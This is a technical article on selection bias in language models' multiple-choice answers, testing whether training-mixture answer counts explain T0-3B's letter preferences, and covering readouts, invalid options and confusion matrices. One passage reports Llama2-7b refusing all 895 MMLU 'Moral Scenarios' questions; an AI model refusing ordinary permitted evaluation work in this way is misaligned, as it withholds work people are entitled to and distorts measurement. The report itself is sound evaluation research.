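# Letter and position bias in language models' multiple-choice answers, and whether answer counts in training data cause it

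## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a question and a short list of possible answers, called options, each with a label such as A or B. Researchers test models with these questions because a program can mark the answers by comparing the model's letter with an answer key. But many models favour certain letters or positions in the list regardless of what the options contain, and some give a letter that isn't among the options. In 2022 the developers of a prompt-testing tool saw signs of both problems in the model T0-3B. They suspected that the cause was its training data, which mixed question sets with different numbers of options. To judge whether they were right, we need to know how a model chooses a letter.

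### From a question to a letter

The model receives the whole question as one piece of text, for example:

```
Question: This lemon is yellow. What colour is this lemon?
Options:
A. grey
B. pink
C. yellow
D. blue
Answer:
```

The question is deliberately trivial. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. The prompt already contains the answer, so a mistake points to trouble with the format rather than missing knowledge. The prompt ends after "Answer:", and the model answers by continuing the text.

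A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. To continue a text it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. "A" and "C" are tokens with their own logits, just like "yellow", "The" and the line break. The formula doesn't restrict the token after "Answer:" to the four letters offered, so even E, which the question never mentions, gets some probability. In a made-up example, a model might give C a probability of 0.46, A 0.30, B 0.07, D 0.05 and E 0.02, and spread the remaining 0.10 over all other tokens. A tester can then take the most probable of the four listed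 letters, or let the model write a response and find the answer in it.

The share of the probability that goes to the answer letters depends on the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put three solved examples before the question, the model Olmo 7B Instruct assigned nearly all the probability to the letter it chose. Without examples, it assigned a smaller share to that letter, although its accuracy was about the same.

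The same experiments show how strongly some models favour the usual letters. A model computes its output in a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into token probabilities to see what the answer would be at that point. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X. In an Olmo and a Qwen model, the intermediate layers still gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the new letters only at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Because A, B, C and D no longer appeared in the prompt, this tendency can only have come from training.

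### Pretraining, instruction tuning and templates

Training usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it further on tasks phrased as requests, each paired with the desired response. The aim is a model that can be prompted, meaning it can carry out a task from a written description without further training on that task.

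The T0 models are an early example. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, started from a version of the language model T5 that had been trained on about a trillion tokens of web text, plus another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction. They fine-tuned it on a training mixture, a set of datasets that each make up a certain share of the training data, covering question answering, summarisation, sentiment classification and several other tasks. They shuffled all the examples together, which gives larger datasets more weight, but capped the weight of any dataset with more than 500,000 examples. The main T0 model has 11 billion parameters, and T0-3B, trained on the same mixture, has 3 billion.

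A dataset entry has separate fields for the question, the list of options and the correct option. Webson and colleagues turned entries into training text using prompt templates, which are fixed patterns of words with gaps for the fields. Each template has an input, which the model reads, and a target, which it learns to produce. Volunteers wrote many templates for each dataset, with different tasks for the model. One entry in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions with five options each, begins "There are 10 apples on an apple tree" and has "math problem" as its correct option. Two of the templates turn this entry into training text as follows.

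| Part of the template | Letter as target | Answer's words as target |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction after the question | Choose the most suitable option | Choose the most suitable option |
| Options in the input | A. park, B. coloring book, C. garden center, D. math problem, and a fifth under E | The same five after dashes, with no letters |
| Target | D | math problem |

Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension dataset in the same mixture, also has templates of both kinds. Its questions have four options, so its letter targets are A to D, while those of CoS-E are A to E.

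The choice of target matters because training acts directly on the target's tokens. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is $-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{input})$. For a single-token target, its slope with respect to the logit of any token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p(t \mid x) - y_t$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. A training step moves logits against this slope. With "D" as the target, the step pushes the logit of D up and pushes all others down, each in proportion to the probability it had. With "math problem" as the target, no letter gets an upward push. A letter that often serves as a target therefore gets many upward pushes. It does not follow that the model ends up with a standing preference for that letter, since the same examples also teach it to let the options decide.

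### The right content under the wrong letter

To answer with a letter, a model must choose an option and match it to its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named the second ability symbol binding. At the time, most testers scored the words of each option separately as a continuation of the question. Robinson and colleagues argued instead for listing the options in the prompt, asking for a single token such as "A", and using that token's probability as the option's probability.

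Answering by letter helped only models that could link each letter to its option. Robinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it assigned the highest probability to A. It still favored A after they swapped pizza and French beans. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options, GPT-3 scored 41.4% when it answered by letter and 57.4% under the best method of scoring the answers' words. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on program code, scored 83.0% by letter and 65.6% by words.

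Scoring words has its own distortions, because common phrases get high probabilities whether or not they answer the question, so that comparison cannot isolate binding. The colour test comes closer, because Wiegreffe and colleagues first asked for the colour without any options, and every model wrote the right word every time. Some of these models still did poorly when they had to give a letter, so the format must be at fault. The Olmo 7B base model's accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model was still weak on harder tests.

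Models' internal activations also suggest that choosing an option and labelling it are separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover information from a model's activations. Just after the last option, the probes could identify which option the model would choose. When the experimenters shuffled the letters but kept the texts in order, the probes at that point still identified the chosen text but not its new letter. The letter became recoverable only close to the answer. Overwriting the relevant part of the activations had almost no effect on the output at the end of the option list, but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. An error can therefore enter at either step. The study used two fairly small models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and did not measure how much of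 any letter or position bias comes from the labelling step.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports something similar for a related task, recalling which attribute the prompt attached to which entity. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe could still, on average, recover the correct pairing from the model's internal state. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

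The mismatch sometimes appears in plain text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read responses from eight models, and they report cases such as "Answer: C. bank" where "bank" was option B. They distinguish this from contradictory reasoning. For example, when asked where most Venus figurines come from, one model wrote that the majority were from Europe and then answered "B. Africa". The letter and word match in that answer, but the answer contradicts the reasoning.

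When binding is weak, a preference for one letter is also more likely to change the answer. By the formula for probabilities, the odds of C against A are $e^{z_C - z_A}$. In the invented lemon example they are 0.46 to 0.30, a logit gap of about 0.43. If training also gave the logit of A a constant bonus of 0.5, the answer would change from C to A. If the model had instead given C 0.95 and A 0.01, the gap would be about 4.6 and the same bonus would not change the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the gaps between the letters in the Olmo model were small when it first learned the format and widened with further training.

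### Letter bias, position bias and invalid options

*Letter bias* is a preference for a particular label, wherever it appears in the list and whichever answer it marks. Suppose the options in the lemon question were labelled D, C, B and A from top to bottom. If a model still favoured A as much as before, even though A was now last, it would have a letter bias.

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the option at a particular place in the list, whatever its label or content. A model biased towards the last place would be more likely to choose the bottom option, whether its label was D, A or a dash.

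*Selection bias* covers both letter bias and position bias. The umbrella term is useful because an ordinary test always puts A first and D last, so it cannot separate the two. *PageRecall* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about scientific literature. Over 50 questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its accuracy of 84% had looked unremarkable. The options were given in only one order, so the test could not show whether the excess of D came from a bias toward the letter or toward the last position.

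Fifty questions is a small sample, and the correct answers were presumably, but not certainly, spread evenly among the letters. For *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, so that each letter was correct 250 times. Llama-30B, a model from Meta, chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C instead, choosing it for 32.3%.

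An *invalid option* is an answer whose label is not among the question's choices. For the lemon question, "E" would be an invalid option, while "D" would be a valid option but the wrong answer. Molfese and colleagues gave their annotators a broader tag, "No valid answer", which also covers refusals, irrelevant replies and self-contradictory responses.

Papers use these terms differently. Zheng and colleagues call letter bias "token bias". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measure how much accuracy changes as the correct option moves through the list, and call this position bias. Their labels stay in alphabetical order, so the correct option's letter changes with its place, and the measurement includes both letter bias and position bias.

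### What depends on the answers

Multiple-choice benchmarks are still a standard way to score language models, and a bias towards one letter or position can change both scores and rankings. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU to A, the accuracy of Llama-30B rose from 53.1% to 68.2% and that of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 67.2% to 65.3%, putting the weaker model ahead. The same bias can affect automated decisions. For instance, when a language model picks the better of two responses by its label, a preference for one label or position favours whichever response has it. The problem is smaller in many recent large models. Li and colleagues tested models with no examples and no reasoning before the answer, and found that moving the correct option changed accuracy on MMLU by up to 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by up to 3.6 points for GPT-5.2.

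## The 2022 observation and the explanation it proposed

The T0-3B observation came from *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022), which demonstrated PromptIDE, a tool for writing prompts. The tool is for people who want a language model to do a task but have no labelled data to train it on, such as a journalist looking for every mention of a legal precedent. Their results depend on the wording of the prompt, and earlier work had found that accuracy on a single task could differ by more than 10 percentage points between the best and worst wordings. PromptIDE lets them try many wordings on a few examples, refine one, and then test it on a larger sample. The tool ran on T0-3B. Three of its developers had also worked on the T0 models, which may be why they looked to the training data for an explanation.

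### The test on RACE

For one of their demonstrations, Strobelt and colleagues used RACE, a set of 97,687 reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) includes a sample passage about the origin of the postage stamp. In the first question about it, pupils complete "The first postage stamp was made" with (A) "in England", (B) "in America", (C) "by Alice" or (D) "in 1910". Lai and colleagues removed every question that didn't have exactly four options when they cleaned the raw data, so E is never a valid option.

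BigScience, the research collaboration that released the T0 models, did not train T0-3B on RACE and lists it as training data only for later variants. If T0-3B favoured certain letters, it must have learned to do so from something other than RACE.

Strobelt and colleagues first compared introducing the four lettered options with "Possible answers:", with "Choose between A, B, C and D:", and with no introduction. The second consistently gave the worst results, even though it was the only one that listed the letters the model could choose. They then tried adding an instruction at the start of the prompt. Most versions performed about the same, but some did worse, including one that began "Please select the correct answer among all of the options." At this stage PromptIDE tests each wording on at most 20 examples, so one question can shift accuracy by five percentage points, and small differences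 mean little.

They picked one prompt, tested it on 100 questions, and reported two findings:

- The model was "often predicting" E, although no question offered it.
- C was always the second most frequent prediction when it was not the correct letter.

Whether the correct answer was A, B or D, C was the model's second most frequent choice. The most natural reading is that the model chose the correct letter most often in each of these groups and that C was its most common mistake. This does not show that C was its most frequent choice overall.

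### The two displays behind the findings

Strobelt and colleagues drew these findings from a confusion matrix and a list of likely tokens, but did not say which finding came from which display. The source matters most for the findings about E.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each correct letter, how often the model chose each letter. To fill it in, PromptIDE uses a ranking readout, meaning that it scores only the listed options and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. The score of an option $a$ is

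$$s(a) = \frac{1}{l_a}\sum_{i=1}^{l_a} \log p_a^i$$

where $l_a$ is the number of tokens in the option and $p_a^i$ is the probability of its $i$-th token. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. For a single-token letter, the score is just the logarithm of its probability, so the tool picks the most probable of A, B, C and D. It never scores E, however probable E may be.

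For each question, PromptIDE records the five tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, whether or not they are listed options. It then groups the questions by correct answer and shows how often each token made the top five in each group and its average rank from 1 to 5.

If PromptIDE worked as its developers describe, we can infer that E appeared only in this second display, which affects what "often predicting" means. In the invented lemon example, E had a probability of only 0.02, less than any of the four valid letters. If no other token had more than 0.02, E would take fifth place and count as one appearance. A model that behaved like this on all 100 questions would put E in the top five 100 times, yet it would never write E if it always chose its most probable token. The four valid letters usually fill four of the five places, and another letter is an obvious candidate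 for the fifth. E's average rank would help show whether it was usually fifth or often first, but Strobelt and colleagues do not discuss it.

The list was meant to suggest better wordings for the answers. When Strobelt and colleagues had T0-3B sort news articles by topic, the model did badly on articles labelled "Technology". In the list, "Science" appeared in the top five for these articles more often than "Technology" did, and accuracy rose substantially when they used "Science" as the label instead.

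Another of their tests shows that such preferences can depend on the exact token, including its capitalisation. The model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When the correct answer was yes, it tended to rank "No" above "Yes", but "yes" above "no" and "True" above "False". A model could favour an answer letter in the same way.

### The explanation, step by step

Strobelt and colleagues suspected "potential class imbalances in the training mixture", meaning that some answers appeared as targets more often than others. The multiple-choice datasets in the mixture ranged from three options per question in CoS-E to eight in QASC, a set of science questions. They wrote that this range "leads to the high frequency of labels A, B, and C."

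One detail, the number of options in CoS-E, appears to be wrong. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, built CoS-E by collecting human explanations for the questions in an existing dataset. That dataset had three options per question in its first version and five in version 1.11, and they released explanations for both. Sanh, Webson and colleagues list version 1.11 in their paper on the T0 models. The general point still holds, because the mixture also includes datasets with three options, such as Social IQA. QASC adds nothing to the letter counts, since none of its templates has a letter as the target.

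The explanation, which can be called the answer-count hypothesis, can be set out as five premises:

1. The datasets in the training mixture have different answer counts, meaning different numbers of options per question.
2. As a result, early letters are more common than late ones as training targets.
3. The model learns these overall frequencies as a standing preference for the more common letters.
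4. It does not fully adjust this preference to the options in the question it is answering.
5. The preference affects its answer when it is unsure which option is correct.

Strobelt and colleagues state the first two. The other three are inferences about what else must be true for the letter counts to explain the model's answers.

A small invented mixture shows how the second premise follows from the first. Suppose it contains 300 questions with three options, 300 with four and 300 with five. Every target is a letter, and the correct answers are spread evenly.

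| Options per question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Five | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All questions | 235 | 235 | 235 | 135 | 60 |

A, B and C are equally common, D is rarer and E is rarest. In a real mixture, the totals would also depend on the size of each dataset, how evenly its correct answers are spread, and how many of its templates ask for a letter.

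The way training works gives the third premise some support. Each example raises the target letter's logit and lowers those of the other letters. If the model can shift a letter's logit by the same amount in every question, training will adjust that amount until the increases and decreases cancel out. At that point the letter's average probability equals its share of the targets, which in the invented mixture is about 26% for C, 15% for D and 7% for E.

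But a model can match these averages without a fixed preference for any letter. It could give E a probability of zero whenever the list stops at C or D, and 20% on average when there are five options. This would also reduce the loss, because the model would no longer assign probability to letters that cannot be correct. Training therefore favors taking the length of the list into account.

This makes the fourth premise the most doubtful, and both findings depend on it. In the four-option row of the table, all four letters are equally common and E never occurs. Fully learning this pattern would not lead a model to favour C over D on RACE, or to give E any noticeable probability. T0-3B had seen lettered questions with four options in training, for example from Cosmos QA, so it had the chance to learn the pattern, but it may have learned it imperfectly. The relabelling experiment by Wiegreffe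 and colleagues showed that letter habits from training can persist inside a model even when the prompt rules those letters out, although in that experiment the final layers corrected for them.

The fifth premise is easier to accept. In the invented mixture, C is 235/135, or about 1.74, times as common as D. If the content of the options alone made D 1.5 times as likely as C, multiplying in the learned ratio would make C about 1.16 times as likely as D. If the content made D ten times as likely, D would still be well ahead. The ratio can therefore change the answer when the model is unsure, and RACE probably left T0-3B unsure on many questions. In 2017 the best models reached only 43% accuracy on it, against a human ceiling of 95%, and Lai and colleagues judged that 59.2% of a sample of its questions required reasoning rather than matching or paraphrasing the text.

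### How well the explanation fits

Even if all five premises hold, the answer-count hypothesis explains only part of the findings. It explains why C would be more common than D, but the same reasoning applies equally to A and B, so it does not explain why C in particular is the usual runner-up.

The pattern for C is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a rough calculation shows that such a pattern is only a little more likely under the hypothesis than by chance. Assume that the correct letter came first in each of the four groups and that second place went at random to one of the other three letters. The probability that some letter would come second in all three groups where it was wrong is then 4/27, or about 15%. If the hypothesis is true in a strong form, so that D never comes second and A, B and C are equally likely to, the probability is 25%.

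A surplus of early letters cannot explain why a model would choose E over A to D, since E is the rarest letter in a mixture like the one in the table. The hypothesis could explain a weaker result, in which E usually ranked just below the four valid letters. E is the target for some questions in version 1.11 of CoS-E, so T0-3B had learned to give E as an answer, unlike most other tokens. If E often ranked first, the model must have had a more serious problem matching its answer to the options in the prompt.

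Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the observation "warrants more investigation". They had tested one model with one prompt on 100 questions, or about 25 per correct letter if the answers were evenly spread. In groups that small, one or two answers could change which letter came second. The letters were also in their usual order, so C was always third, and the preference could have been for the position rather than the letter. Most importantly, they did not test whether the training mixture caused the pattern, which would have required training otherwise identical models on mixtures with different letter frequencies and comparing their answers.

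## Reading the answer and counting invalid options

PromptIDE's ranking readout could never record E as T0-3B's answer. Only a generated readout, in which the model writes freely and the tester looks for the answer in the text, can show that a model chose an invalid option.

### The ranking readout

For each listed option, the tester looks up the probability of every token, given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. The model generates no text. PromptIDE averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. Other testers add them up, which gives the whole option's log probability.

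The two scores can pick different options when the answers are words. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge themselves in water choosing between a puddle and a whirlpool bath. Suppose "puddle" is one token with probability 0.20, and "whirlpool bath" is three tokens with probabilities 0.15, 0.9 and 0.9. "Puddle" then has the higher summed log-probability (−1.61 against −2.11), but "whirlpool bath" has the higher average (−0.70 against −1.61). The two scores are identical for single-letter options.

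Ranking requires access to token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, obtained the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, and the answer letters were consistently among them. It could not get probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or two reasoning models.

Testers often rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1, which hides how much probability the model gave to other outputs. If A has 0.20 and all the listed letters together have 0.40, A becomes 0.50 after rescaling. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both the raw and the rescaled figure, and keeping both is sensible.

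### The generated readout

To generate a response, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it stops or reaches a length limit. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. A program, another model or a person then extracts the answer from the response.

Take the lemon question again, where C is "yellow", with new invented probabilities for the first token:

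| First token | The | A | C | B | D | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A ranking readout returns A, but under greedy decoding the model starts with "The" and might continue "lemon is yellow, so the answer is C." Some of the probability of "A" may belong to sentences that begin "A lemon is", in which case the ranking readout counts the article "A" as an answer.

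Suppose E has probability 0.35, C 0.30, A 0.15, B 0.10 and D 0.05. The ranking readout returns C, and the tester marks it correct. Under greedy decoding, the model writes E, an invalid option.

A tester who has only the letters' probabilities can still check whether an unlisted token could be the most probable. No unlisted token can have more than the probability left over after adding up the listed letters. In this example 0.40 is left over, more than C's 0.30, so an unlisted token might come first. In the lemon example at the start, the four letters' probabilities added up to 0.88. That left 0.12, less than C's 0.46, so no unlisted token could have come first.

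A high total shows that the model follows the format, but not that its answers are correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues (2023) found that listing the options in the prompt substantially raised the total, but accuracy fell for some models, including OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

A low total is also ambiguous. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 small open models on whether statements were true, with four lettered replies to choose from. In 17 models, the four letters had a combined first-token probability of about zero, but the ranking readout still produced a letter every time. When the models wrote their answers, six gave mostly unusable output, such as repeating the whole list of options without choosing one.

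Khatun and Brown took the near-zero totals as a sign that the models did not understand the task, but that cannot be right for all 17. One of them, zephyr-7b-alpha, gave few or no unusable answers when it generated text freely, so its total was probably near zero because its answers began with something other than a letter.

### How often the readouts disagreed

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter. They measured the disagreement between the most probable letter at the start of the response and the answer in the text, which they identified using a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled responses.

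| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7b-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Part of the problem was that some models didn't begin their answers with the letter. The Llama2 models always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text answers. Selection bias also appeared smaller when measured from the text answers for every model except Mistral.

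Refusals caused a different distortion. Llama2-7b refused all 895 questions in the "Moral Scenarios" part of MMLU, but the ranking readout still assigned it an answer to each. For the text readout, Wang and colleagues measured selection bias by how much accuracy varied with the correct letter. Because the model got nothing right under any letter, the measure was zero, which would normally indicate no bias.

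These rates describe models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024, and are weak evidence about current systems. Molfese and colleagues later showed that how well a readout matches human judgement depends heavily on the prompt. They compared each readout with human readers' judgements of eight small models' responses, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. First-token ranking scored 74.7 out of 100 when the prompt left the format open and 94.1 when it required a form such as "Answer: C". Such an instruction helps only if the model follows it, which Gemma and Llama2 often did not.

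### Extracting a letter from text

Simple extraction rules can mistake the word "A" for an answer, which distorts measurements of letter bias. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* takes the first character of the response if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches backwards for a letter standing alone. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, uses the first standalone capital that is a valid option. Given "A lemon is yellow, so the answer is C", both rules return A instead of C.

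Both rules can also record an invalid answer as a valid one. If a model answers a four-option question with "E, because neither A nor D fits", the rules skip E and return A or D. To count invalid options, a program must first identify whichever letter the model gave as its answer, then check whether the question offered it.

Patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter are safer, but they miss some answers. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, Molfese and colleagues found that their patterns matched nothing in 0.6% of responses when the prompt fixed the format, and in 8.2% when it asked for reasoning first. Many of these responses contained an answer. One of the paper's examples ends "The most probable answer may be C." A tester who counts every miss as invalid will overstate the number of invalid answers.

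Language models trained to extract answers tend to make the opposite error, reporting an answer when the response has no valid one. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a pair of such models, on 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another. Human annotators would label these "No valid answer", but the larger xFinder model did so for 1.9% of them and the smaller for 0.6%. When a response named no answer at all, xFinder sometimes solved the question and reported its own answer.

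Checking a sample by hand shows which kind of mistake an extraction rule tends to make. Khatun and Brown checked 1,809 verdicts from their extraction script and found that 95% were correct. The script was wrong in about 8% of the cases where it reported a letter, but in only 1% of the cases where it reported that the response contained no answer.

### What to count as invalid

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, mark a response as invalid in any of four cases:

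- It contains no option letter that the program can extract.
- It gives several incompatible letters and no clear final answer.
- The model refuses to answer.
- The letter is not among the options for that question.

Only the last case is an invalid option in the sense used here, so it needs its own count, broken down by letter and by the number of options in the question. A model that refuses 5% of questions and one that answers E to 5% of four-option questions have the same overall invalid rate, but only the second result is relevant to the answer-count hypothesis. Recording which responses hit the length limit also helps, since a longer limit might have produced a valid letter.

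Some researchers call a listed option "invalid" when none of the options is correct. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. A response passed if it pointed out the problem or supplied the right number. GPT-4o never passed unless the prompt warned that the answer might be missing, and then only 0.9% of the time. Llama 3.1-405B passed 42.5% of the time without the warning and always with it.

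Newer models still choose an option when none is correct. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions, told models to abstain if nothing listed was right, and warned of a penalty for wrong choices. Even on questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. These errors count here as failures to reject the list, not as invalid options, because the chosen letters were among those offered.

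A test can also include an option that its rules forbid. *Obedience or Vigilance* (Liou, Tang and Yen, 2026) added a tempting option E to questions with options A to D, to see whether models would stay within the original four. A model that picks this E breaks the test's rule but chooses a label that was in the prompt, whereas T0-3B's E was not in the prompt.

### Scoring invalid answers

Testers score invalid answers as wrong, give them the credit a random guess would earn, or leave them out. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions:

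| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 62 |
| Wrong, but a listed option | 28 | 38 |
| Invalid | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy if invalid answers are wrong | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy if each earns 0.25 | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy if excluded | 68.2% | 62.0% |

Model Y scores higher than X under the first rule and lower under the other two. A ranking readout would replace each of X's 12 invalid answers with the listed letter X gives the highest probability, so X could score anywhere from 60% to 72%.

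*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts invalid answers as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from raising its score by declining to answer hard questions. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, scored each invalid answer as 0.25 instead. They were testing models with unusual prompts, some of which left out the question, and thought it unfair to penalise a model for confusion that the prompt had probably caused. They also ran the analysis with invalid answers marked wrong, and their conclusions did not change.

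Excluding invalid answers is the riskiest choice when they cluster on hard questions, because the remaining questions are then easier than the full set. *When Synthetic Users Fail* excludes them but also reports the result with each one counted as a failure. A study of letter bias can avoid having to choose by publishing the three counts in the top half of the table, so that readers can calculate any of the scores themselves.

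### How common invalid answers are

With solved examples in the prompt, invalid answers were rare in most models by 2024. Balepur and colleagues tested four open models on three benchmarks with nine kinds of prompt. In 100 of the 108 combinations, more than 95% of the outputs were valid. With the ordinary prompt, LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral gave valid answers at least 99.8% of the time on every benchmark, but Falcon 40B did so only 85.2% of the time on MMLU.

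Ravikiran and Vohra tested more recent models without solved examples and asked them to answer with just a letter. Some prompts claimed that an expert or another source had chosen a particular wrong option. On these prompts, the invalid rate was 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B, 0.2% for Gemma 4 and 11.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On prompts without such a claim, the rate for all four models together was 4.9%. Claude did not necessarily name unlisted letters, because its invalid rate would also include refusals and explanations that the length limit cut off before a final answer.

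Neither study reports unlisted letters separately, so their figures are only upper limits on how often models choose an invalid option. UnifiedQA is a closer comparison for T0-3B because it is also a fine-tuned version of T5, trained on question answering. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that it produced a listed option for 99.4% of OpenBookQA questions. Its training was narrower than T0-3B's, but this result gives some reason to doubt that T0-3B would often have written E on RACE if its developers had let it answer freely.

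## Building and reading the confusion matrix

Suppose a tester runs a model on 100 four-option questions and records the correct letter and the model's letter for each, even when the model gives a letter that wasn't an option. The confusion matrix has a row for each correct letter, a column for each valid answer, and an extra column for invalid answers. Each question adds one to the cell for its correct letter and the model's answer.

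The tester should shuffle the options beforehand so that each letter is correct equally often, here 25 times. Published benchmarks are often slightly uneven. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that D is correct for 27.7% of the questions in MMLU-Redux and A for 22.3%, so a model that answered every question correctly would choose D more often than A.

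In this invented example every invalid answer is an E. A real test may also need columns for refusals and for responses with no recognisable answer.

| Correct letter | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E (invalid) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 25 |
| Total | 21 | 21 | 36 | 17 | 5 | 100 |

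C is the most common mistake in every row where it is wrong, which is the pattern Strobelt and colleagues reported for T0-3B.

### Recall and precision

The model's correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 15 + 14 + 20 + 13 = 62, so accuracy is 62%. For each letter, recall is the share of questions with that correct letter that the model got right, calculated from the letter's row. Precision is the share of the model's choices of that letter that were right, calculated from the letter's column.

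| Letter | Times correct | Times chosen | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 21 | 15/25 = 60% | 15/21 = 71% |
| B | 25 | 21 | 14/25 = 56% | 14/21 = 67% |
| C | 25 | 36 | 20/25 = 80% | 20/36 = 56% |
| D | 25 | 17 | 13/25 = 52% | 13/17 = 76% |

C has the highest recall and the lowest precision. Its recall is high partly because the model chooses C so often. The model chose C on 16 of the 75 questions where C was wrong, while it wrongly chose A 6 times, B 7 times and D 4 times. If recall were high only because the questions with C as the answer happened to be easy, the model would have no reason to choose C on the other questions, and precision would be high too.

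Recall and precision have the same numerator, so recall divided by precision equals the number of times the model chose the letter divided by the number of times that letter was the correct answer. This ratio is 36/25, or 1.44, for C and 17/25, or 0.68, for D.

Accuracy shows none of this because it depends only on the diagonal's total, not on where the errors fall. A model with 15 or 16 correct answers in every row and evenly scattered errors would also score 62%. The two models' scores would differ on another answer key. If recall stayed the same, the model in the example would score 80% on a test where every answer was C and 52% on one where every answer was D.

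The imbalance is easier to see in the errors alone. Of the 33 wrong answers that named a listed option, 16 were C. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct favoured D and Bloomz-7b1 favoured A, and both preferences were stronger among the questions the models got wrong. Part of this difference arises because correct answers always match the key, which dilutes any preference in the totals.

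### Three summary measures

To compare models, researchers reduce the matrix to a single number. Zheng and colleagues introduced the standard deviation of recalls, or RStd:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1 - \bar r)^2 + (r_2 - \bar r)^2 + \dots + (r_k - \bar r)^2}{k}}$$

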